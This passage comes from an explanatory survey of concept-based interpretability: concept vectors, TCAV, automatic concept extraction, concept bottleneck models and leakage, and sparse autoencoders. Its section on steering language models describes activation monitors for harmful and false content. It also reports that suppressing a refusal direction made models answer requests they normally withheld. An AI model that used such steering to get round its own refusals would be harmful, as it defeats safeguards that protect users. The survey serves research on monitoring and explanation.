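2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the region M where it exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L, adding up pixels over all the images: overlap = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the largest overlap, provided it is above 0.04.

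The cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit's regions and the hooked beaks each cover 100,000 pixels, with 8,000 in common. The overlap is 8,000/192,000, or 0.042, so the unit counts as a detector of hooked beaks although 92% of its regions lie elsewhere. Even so, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off in ResNet, the network with the best results, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

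Bau and colleagues asked people to judge each unit's name against the image patches to which the unit responded most. For the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people could already describe. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, while objects and parts appeared mostly in the last one.

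They also tested whether concepts match single units better than random combinations of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of a layer, so that each new unit was a combination of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation in its next layer computes exactly the same outputs. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual units, although the network's accuracy did not depend on that alignment.

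A network may represent a concept in a combination of units even when no single unit matches it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, report that Fong and colleagues represented concepts better with combinations of channels than with single ones. A single unit may also need a compound description, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". If a unit responds to something nobody labelled, Network Dissection gives it a poor match or none.

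### Concept vectors and TCAV

A unit named "striped" might have no effect on whether the network classifies an animal as a zebra. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) connected concepts to outputs with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects images that show a concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images. A program runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the activations of the concept images.

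Let a(x) be the layer's activations for an image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a class score. The derivative of the class score along the concept vector is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The directional derivative S(x) is positive if a tiny step in the direction of the concept would raise the class score for image x. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative along "striped", the score is 0.8.

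The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the network's output. If the derivative were 0.01 for 80 photographs and −1 for the other 20, the score would still be 0.8, although the average derivative would be about −0.19.

A score of 0.8 can also arise by chance. Even a linear classifier trained on two random sets of images gives a vector perpendicular to its boundary, and photographs of one class often respond to that vector in the same way because their gradients are similar. If h is linear, the gradient is identical for every photograph, so any vector scores either 0 or 1. When the gradients are similar but not identical, random vectors might score 0.9, 0.2, 0.85 and 0.05, which average 0.5, and a single 0.8 would not stand out.

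Kim and colleagues deal with this by training the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random images and using a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) describes a further control, which is to train vectors on pairs of random image sets as well. If the score for "striped" stays near 0.8 in every run while the scores for the random vectors vary widely, chance is an unlikely explanation.

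The test removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. *Best of both worlds* (2021) found that scores for irrelevant concepts such as "dotted" and "zigzagged" can vary widely. But a concept can pass the test without being important. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, so even an average score of 0.52 would differ significantly from 0.5.

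To check TCAV against a separate measure of what a network relies on, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. The captions were correct more often for some networks than for others. The researchers then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people used heat maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

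TCAV also helped diagnose errors in a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

### How the examples change the concept

All 500 runs of the significance test use the same concept images, so the test cannot detect a problem with those images. For example, suppose the gull model's inputs stand in for a layer's activations, and a simpler model uses only the water, f = w. Suppose also that every example of a hooked beak was photographed at sea and every comparison photograph was taken on land, with grey backs equally common in both sets. The linear classifier cannot separate the beak from the water, so its "hooked beak" vector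 is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The derivative of f along this vector is 0.71 for every photograph, so "hooked beak" gets a TCAV score of 1 even though the model does not use the beak.

If half the photographs in each set were taken at sea, the vector would be (0, 1, 0), and the derivative and the score would both be 0. Retraining against other photographs taken on land would not reveal the mistake. Kim and colleagues saw a real case of such mixing when they built a vector from photographs of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits.

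*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of examples affects explanations. It explained one scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of the 123 units it labelled. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

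The concept vectors changed too. The researchers compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For 32 concepts, the average similarity between the two versions was below 0.1, even though both versions recognised their concepts well. This can happen because a layer with hundreds of activations has many directions that separate the same two sets of images. High accuracy on a concept's examples therefore does not show that a vector is the network's only or main representation of that concept.

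A simpler method, which predicts the classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each image, was just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. It explained "hockey arena" by the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" was among the top concepts for cornfields only with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept images that resemble the model's training data.

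They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, "bathroom" was explained by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on whether the classifier first recognises these objects and then works out the room from them. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured how learnable the concepts were using a different network from the one they were explaining.

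### Extracting concepts without labels

A user of TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which extracts concepts from images of one class. It cuts the images into segments, runs each segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations and discards outliers. Each remaining group counts as a concept and receives a TCAV score. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool built on ACE, uses 50 images per class by default and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It then sorts the resulting segments, up to 7,250 of them, into ten groups. A person still has to look at the groups and decide what, if anything, each one shows.

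CRAFT, a later method, replaces grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, describe the method and its weaknesses. The program puts the activations of n image crops into a matrix A, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers such that

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, with concept vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a crop with activations (4, 1, 3) contains 2 of the first and 1 of the second. Because no entry in U or W can be negative, concepts can only add to one another. CRAFT can also split a concept into narrower ones. It rates each concept by how much of the variation in the output comes from varying the amount of that concept.

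The factorisation minimises the difference between A and UWᵀ without accounting for how the rest of the network uses the activations, so a small error in a direction that strongly affects the output can change the prediction. Bhusal and colleagues took images that a network had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%.

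Their own method, FACE (faithful automatic concept extraction), adds a term to the quantity being minimised:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities for the original activations and the reconstruction. The number λ sets how heavily a difference in predictions counts. With the KL term, accuracy on the reconstructions stayed at 100% for every class in the same test.

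Bhusal and colleagues compared the methods on two networks and three image collections, extracting 25 concepts per class. They ran the deletion and insertion tests on concepts instead of input features and recorded the network's accuracy. They report the area above the deletion curve, so a higher value is better on both measures.

| Network and images | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE | Insertion, CRAFT | Insertion, FACE |
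|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.752 | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.691 | 0.894 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.646 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.571 | 0.905 | 0.764 | 0.974 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.592 | 0.649 | 0.960 | 0.978 |

FACE did better in every comparison, though on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, its lead was small compared with the variation between runs. On ImageNet and COCO, tying the concepts too strongly to the predictions, with λ at 1,000 or more, made them less faithful by these measures.

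FACE's reconstructions preserve the predictions, as expected, because the method optimises for this. The deletion results are more informative, but like deletion in images, they may depend on how the network treats activations that no real image produces. The added term also applies to all 25 concepts together. It ensures that the set preserves the predictions, but another set might do so equally well.

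The concepts that FACE finds can be less intuitive than CRAFT's. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's main concept was the hair, while FACE's covered facial features. If FACE is right, the network relies partly on the face to recognise grey hair, which would be useful to know. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people can recognise FACE's concepts, and the method applies only to convolutional networks.

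*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids unnamed groups by starting with the names of visual attributes. A program lists attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model finds them in the images. The concept vector is the difference between the average activations of segments that show the attribute and those of segments that show other attributes. The paper separately tests whether the vector matches new examples of its concept and whether it points in a direction that raises the class score, so a vector can pass one test and fail the other.

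Twenty-five concepts may be close to the most that people will read. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 participants explanations of different lengths and asked them to find the listed concepts in images. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when given 8, but 57% when given 32. Most wanted no more than 32, whereas some earlier methods had used hundreds or more. Even with 8 concepts, participants predicted the model's output correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for explanations by example, a small difference given how widely individual results varied.

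### When the model does not use what a probe can read

A probe is a linear classifier trained to find a concept in a network's activations. Its success shows only that the information is there. In the gull model, a probe can recover the grey perfectly from the inputs, but the decision never depends on it. Lee and colleagues point out that because researchers train a probe separately from the network, it may detect a correlation that a real network does not use. A probe's success also does not show that the network learned the concept, since probes have found sentiment even in randomised copies of BERT.

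Unlike a probe, TCAV uses a derivative to measure how the output responds to the concept vector. But the derivative only describes the response to a very small step, and there may be no real image in that direction. Researchers can make larger changes instead. Lee and colleagues describe an image generator that produced fewer trees when researchers removed the units associated with trees. In another study they cite, researchers suppressed or doubled neurons in BERT that seemed to hold a fact and measured how well it still completed sentences about that fact. Both experiments are interventions, because the experimenter changes the supposed cause and observes the effect.

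*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes intervening on the concept itself rather than on the activations. The framework has three components: the model to be explained, a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, and a mapping that turns a set of concepts into an input such as an image. To test a concept, the program changes it, works out the effects on other concepts, generates the new input and runs the model to be explained on that input.

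The result is a probability of sufficiency, which answers the question: when both the concept and the output are absent, how likely is it that adding the concept would produce the output? In symbols, with c for the concept and y for the output:

PS = P(y would be 1 if c were set to 1 | c = 0, y = 0)

In the gull model, four of the eight possible inputs have no water, and none of them produces the decision "gull". Adding water changes the decision for the two that have a hooked beak. If all eight inputs are equally likely and the three concepts do not affect one another, the probability of sufficiency is 0.5 for water, 0.5 for the hooked beak and 0 for the grey back, even though a probe could read the grey back perfectly.

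For photographs, the answer also depends on the causal model. Suppose a classifier recognises old people only by their grey hair. Making a person older changes the output if, in the causal model, age turns hair grey, but not if age and hair colour are unrelated. Both can be correct answers to different questions, so Bjøru and colleagues insist that readers must know the assumptions behind an explanation. When the data do not fully determine the causal model, their framework can give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Mapping concepts to images is another source of error, because a generator that adds a hooked beak might also change the background.

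### Steering and monitoring language models

Concept vectors also exist in large language models, where they can serve to change a model's output as well as to explain it. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues developed a general method for this in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which the journal Science published in February 2026. To find "conspiracy theorist", for example, they collect the model's activations for 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 others, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. They train a nonlinear predictor p, called a recursive feature machine, to tell the two sets apart, and compute

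M = (1/n) Σ ∇p(aᵢ) ∇p(aᵢ)ᵀ

The concept vector for each layer is the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which the predictor's output changes most over the n examples. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations while the model generates text. To monitor it, they measure how far the activations point along the concept's directions and combine the results from all layers into one prediction.

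UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that researchers looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. Finding one took less than a minute on a single graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. The method requires access to a model's activations, and the researchers could not test it on closed commercial models.

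An early version of the paper compared monitors with asking a model to judge the text. It used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect monitor. On harmful content, a monitor built on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.85, while the same model scored 0.43 as a judge. The advantage could disappear on false statements, where the best monitor with the smaller Gemma-2-9B scored 0.888 and the model itself scored 0.887. Monitors built with ordinary linear regression often came close to the new method, so much of the benefit seems to come from reading activations, whichever of these methods is used.

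The choice of method mattered more for steering. When the researchers steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, their vectors gave the best results on average, while vectors from principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation, produced no valid programs. In another test, they added a vector for Isaac Newton to a model's activations and asked about the American footballer Cam Newton, and the model described an English mathematician. With a linear-regression vector for the footballer, the model credited Newton with both the laws of motion and the invention of baseball.

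Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that a direction learned by telling texts apart can also steer a model. Suppose a layer had two activations, English sentences lay along the line from (−5, 0) to (5, 0), and the Chinese translation of each lay 3 to the right and 1 up. The second activation alone separates the languages perfectly, so a probe could use the direction (0, 1). But adding (0, 1) to the sentence at (2, 0) gives (2, 1), which is the translation of the sentence at (−1, 0). The correct translation is at (5, 1). They consider it an open question why the direction that separates texts and the direction that steers so often coincide in real models.

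Successful steering shows that a direction can change a model's output, which a probe cannot show. It does not show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, since strong steering may have effects that never occur otherwise. Weakening a concept comes closer to testing whether the model relies on it. When the researchers weakened the concept of refusal, models gave answers they would normally have withheld.

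A steering vector may still carry more than the concept it is named after. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on two language models and measured their effects on both the intended behaviour and others. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations severely disturbed other concepts. If steering a model towards "honesty" changed its answers, an experimenter would therefore have to rule out other properties in the same vector as the cause.

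## Models built to decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "hooked beak", from the input, then predicts its output from that list alone. Concept vectors, by contrast, describe a network that learned its task without them, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether the network uses the concept. Anyone can read a bottleneck model's list and change a value that is wrong. Both benefits depend on each value containing information only about the concept it is named after.

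### From input to concepts to output

Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a small change to a modern network. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match human labels. The model then has two parts:

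ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The concept predictor g turns the input x into concept values ĉ, and the label predictor f turns those values into the output ŷ. Training requires examples with labels for both the concepts c and the correct output y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the output from the true concept labels. The label predictor never encounters g's mistakes until the model is in use.
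- Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on g's predictions.
- Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

In the joint formula, L_Y measures the error in the output, L_C measures the error in each concept, and λ sets how much concept errors count. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network whose units need not match any concept.

The gull formula could serve as a label predictor if a network supplied its three inputs from a photograph. Suppose the network misses the hooked beak of a gull at sea and outputs (1,0,1). The score is 0.5, so the decision is "not gull". A birdwatcher who can see the hook changes the beak's value to 1, which raises the score to 1 and changes the decision to "gull" without any retraining. The formula also shows the water background with its weight of 0.5, so readers can see the shortcut.

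Koh and colleagues tested their models on knee X-rays and on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The X-ray models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to predict a four-level grade of arthritis, and the bird models used 112 yes/no attributes to identify the species. On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, the joint model was 80.1% accurate, the independent model 76.0% and the ordinary network 82.5%.

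They simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independently trained model did best, since its label predictor had learned from true concepts. But one joint model, trained with λ at only 0.01, became slightly less accurate when given the correct concepts.

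### How a concept value can carry extra information

Suppose a model sorts photographs of zebras, tigers and lions, all equally common, using only the concept "striped". With a plain yes or no, it could recognise the lions but would have to guess between zebras and tigers, so it would be right two thirds of the time. Joint training can improve on this by leading the concept predictor to score zebras 0.9, tigers 0.6 and lions 0.1. Both 0.9 and 0.6 count as "striped", so the concept predictions are 100% accurate. The label predictor can treat values above 0.75 as zebras, values from 0.5 to 0.75 as tigers and lower values as lions, so the labels are also 100% accurate.

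This is leakage, information about the output that passes through the concept layer without being part of the named concepts. It makes the explanation "zebra, because striped" misleading, since tigers are striped too. It can also cause an accurate correction to a concept to produce a wrong output. If a tiger in long grass gets 0.3 for "striped", the model classifies it as a lion. If a user sees the stripes and changes the value to 1, the output becomes "zebra".

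Almudévar and colleagues state the missing requirement as an equation. In Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, it is

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Zⱼ is the value of the unit for concept j, X is the input and Cⱼ is that concept's true value. Once someone knows whether the animal is striped, the unit's value should give no further information about the photograph. In the zebra example, the value still differs between zebras and tigers, which gives one bit of information for the two thirds of photographs that show stripes, or 0.67 bits on average.

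Ordinary training rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. Almudévar and colleagues add such a penalty. For a yes/no concept, it is based on the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Zebras and tigers then have the same target. The targets also provide the number to use when correcting a unit's value. In Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird model, the label predictor took raw scores as input, and these would have to be infinite to mean "certainly present", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores.

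Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor also prevents the zebra trick. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on three image collections and found that graded concept values leaked more information than rounded ones. However, the models with rounded values were often less accurate and harder to train.

### Two measures of leakage

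Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing each predicted concept with its true label. Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the output before any concept is known. For the three animals it is 1.58 bits. The true label for "striped" removes 0.92 bits of it, while the leaky value removes all 1.58, so the score is 0.42. The interconcept leakage score, ICL, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true labels do:

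ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues corrected every concept in a model and measured how far its accuracy then fell below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this shortfall. Two of their models were 99.0% and 99.1% accurate, but after correction one had no shortfall and the other fell 30 percentage points short.

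Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. ICL's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was weaker than CTL's on all but one dataset. The correlation for an older measure ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL's correlation was lowest on photographs of skin lesions, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall. A low CTL score in medical work is therefore not enough to show that corrections are safe.

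The same experiments identified four causes of leakage:

- Concept errors count for too little in training. Raising λ reduces leakage, though never to zero, and a very high λ can prevent the model from learning its task.
- The concept values can hold more than the labels, as when a graded number represents a yes/no concept.
- The list of concepts is incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
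- The label predictor is too simple. If the output depends on a combination of concepts and the label predictor can only add them up, the concept values come to encode the combination. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The fourth cause could affect the gull model. A label predictor that only adds cannot compute 0.2*bg, so joint training might raise the beak's value whenever the back is grey.

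A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.0017 for an energy-based design, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The score is low only because the energy-based design predicts from the image instead of from its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training photographs and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the photographs, so a model that decides through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing. The paper found strong leakage in LF-CBM, a "label-free" design that needs no human concept labels.

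### Concept Embedding Models

Concept Embedding Models give each concept more room than a single number. For every concept, the network produces one vector v⁺ for "present" and another v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

A user sees only p and can correct it by setting it to 1 or 0. The model computes both vectors anew from each image, and training compares only p with the concept label, so the vectors can carry any information that helps predict the output.

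Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors contained information about the output at every setting tried, and that stronger concept training increased the information the vectors held about other concepts. They also cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy on CUB essentially unchanged. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much of the decision a user can see. Their Concept Embedding Model was 67.5% accurate. A classifier given only the displayed probabilities reached 52.2%, while one given the vectors reached 68.6%.

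These models nevertheless tend to respond well to corrections, because their training includes simulated ones. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, this training made the vector for the concept's true state more informative about the output than the other vector. A correction selects that vector, so it can improve the output by giving the label predictor more hidden information. A rise in accuracy after corrections is therefore weak evidence that the label predictor in these models uses the concepts as a person would.

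### Whether the predictor notices the concept

A concept value can also be free of leakage of the kind in the zebra example and still come from the wrong part of the picture. This is likely with CUB because Koh and colleagues dealt with noisy annotations by giving every photograph of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. Saralajew and colleagues found that these species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time, partly because a leg or a tail is often out of view. A concept predictor that scores 95% on the species-level labels must therefore be inferring many attributes from the species.

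*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests concept predictors on images of birds with only one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A sound predictor should detect the new attribute and stop reporting the old one. To make each image, an image generator produced two pictures together, one from a prompt for the altered blue jay, for example, and one from a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. It shared information between them so that the unusual attribute appeared. A vision-language model and human raters then filtered the results, leaving 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 attributes.

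| Percentage correct | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | All concepts, ordinary CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. That comparison is somewhat harsh, since a model that usually predicts an attribute is absent will also score below 50%. One model marked the old attribute as absent every time and detected the new one in 0.4% of cases. The ordinary bottlenecks' results are harder to excuse, because they missed most of the new attributes and still predicted the old one about half the time. Training the independent model on annotations of individual photographs did not help it detect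 new attributes, so the species-level labels cannot be the whole explanation.

Saralajew and colleagues located the evidence more precisely with a network that computed each concept value from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. When they trained it on species-level labels, the strongest response was near the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network was mostly using the head, which identifies the species, to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. When they trained it on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

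They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the Concept Embedding Model, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Someone reading the list of concepts would have seen almost no sign of what changed the prediction.

### Who chooses the concepts

Koh and colleagues used attributes that radiologists and birdwatchers already rely on. Such a list is complete if the input adds nothing about the correct output once the concepts are known, but few lists are complete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". A strict bottleneck would lose accuracy, and experts cannot foresee or afford to label every concept a future task might need.

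Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends what he calls benign leakage, in which a model uses information outside its list of concepts but its output still improves when a person supplies correct concepts. He proposes training models to be accurate when all the concepts have been corrected. He adds that even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions if its list is incomplete. That last point is doubtful, because a strict bottleneck with a short list makes more mistakes but still derives every output from the concept values it shows.

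Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for high-risk uses. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body that these concepts don't cover. A model that encodes information about the spread in its "tumour grade" will recommend better treatments, but a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase that information. If no further concepts are available, they would not use a concept-based model.

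The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. If a model improves when someone corrects its concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga takes that as a sign that it uses them properly, but the results on Concept Embedding Models weaken that evidence. His case is strongest when the user mainly wants an accurate output and a way to give the model hints, and much weaker when the concept list has to serve as the reason for a decision.

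### Taking the concepts from a trained network

Developers who lack expert labels often ask a language model for a list of concepts. For skin lesions, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that such lists included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", neither of which a photograph of a lesion can show. Their own method, M-CBM, starts from what an image classifier has already learned:

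1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations to obtain a set of latents.
2. Discard latents that are rarely or never active, provided that this costs almost none of the information the classifier needs.
3. Show GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, ten images that strongly activate a latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not. It proposes a name, which may not be the name of a class. A program merges names with nearly identical meanings.
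4. Have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
5. Train a concept predictor on these annotations, using the original classifier's activations as its input.
6. Train a linear label predictor on the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

The fourth step is included because a name is only a guess about what a latent responds to. De Santis and colleagues tie each value to its name by training on annotations instead of using the latents directly. The explanations apply to the resulting model's decisions, not to those of the classifier it came from. Naming and annotation cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

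The penalty in the last step shortens explanations and also limits leakage. Earlier studies had shown that with enough concepts, an unrestricted linear label predictor can reconstruct the original activations and match the original model's accuracy, even if the "concepts" are random words. De Santis and colleagues control this with the number of contributing concepts (NCC), the average number needed to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs. If six concepts contribute 4, −3, 2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10. The largest three add up to 9 and the largest four to 9.6, so four concepts are needed to reach 95%. The limit applies to the average, and smaller contributions can remain, although MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes it as five concepts for each prediction.

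| Accuracy at an NCC of 5 (%) | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM, altered | 69.1 | 64.6 | Too costly |
| LF-CBM | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| DN-CBM | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |

M-CBM was the most accurate bottleneck on all three collections, but it was 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the original classifier. DN-CBM also uses a sparse autoencoder but works only with CLIP, so its lower scores partly reflect a different underlying network. De Santis and colleagues altered VLG-CBM because the original version looks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, so a concept amounts to a class label. That version nearly matched the unrestricted classifier on birds even with random words as concepts.

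M-CBM has some leakage too. On birds, its real concepts were clearly more accurate than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similarly accurate from about 10 upwards. The method also cannot guarantee that the concept predictor uses the right evidence. M-CBM misdiagnosed one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma after detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. Setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis. The concept list showed where the mistake was, but not why the network detected the nests.

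Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and UC San Diego combine concepts found by a sparse autoencoder with concepts chosen by the user. Their method, CB-SAE, scores each latent of a trained autoencoder on how interpretable it is and how well it steers the model, then removes the weak ones. It replaces them with units trained on user-chosen concepts that the remaining latents do not cover.

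### Bottlenecks in language models

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several earlier designs for text. Text Bottleneck Models classify a text through concepts written in ordinary language and often proposed by another language model. Concept Bottleneck LLMs use concepts to classify text or to control what a larger model generates. Gated Concept Adapters, by contrast, learn unnamed concept dimensions at several layers, so someone still has to interpret them.

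A fixed list of concepts constrains a model even more when it has to write about anything. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add an unnamed channel beside the concepts and train it adversarially to contain no information about them. Koh and colleagues suggested something similar in 2020, because an ordinary side channel could let a concept keep affecting the output after a user had corrected it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead describes a model with a much larger list, Steerling, which has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 concepts. That list is too long for anyone to read in full, so a user would need to see only the few concepts that mattered to a given output.

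*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with free text. One model writes a caption for an image, and a classifier predicts the class from the caption alone. The classifier is trained separately, so it cannot influence how the captions are written. Because it receives words instead of concept scores, it also cannot use the difference between a score of 0.9 and one of 0.6. However, a caption that named the species would reveal the class without explaining the prediction.

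## Sparse autoencoders and automatically described latents

M-CBM and CB-SAE both take their concepts from the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so nobody has to list the concepts in advance. This suits language models, because no list could cover everything they write about, but each latent has to be named afterwards.

### Why single neurons are hard to name

Network Dissection named some units of image networks directly, which is simpler than naming latents, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their activation alone does not show which of their meanings applies.

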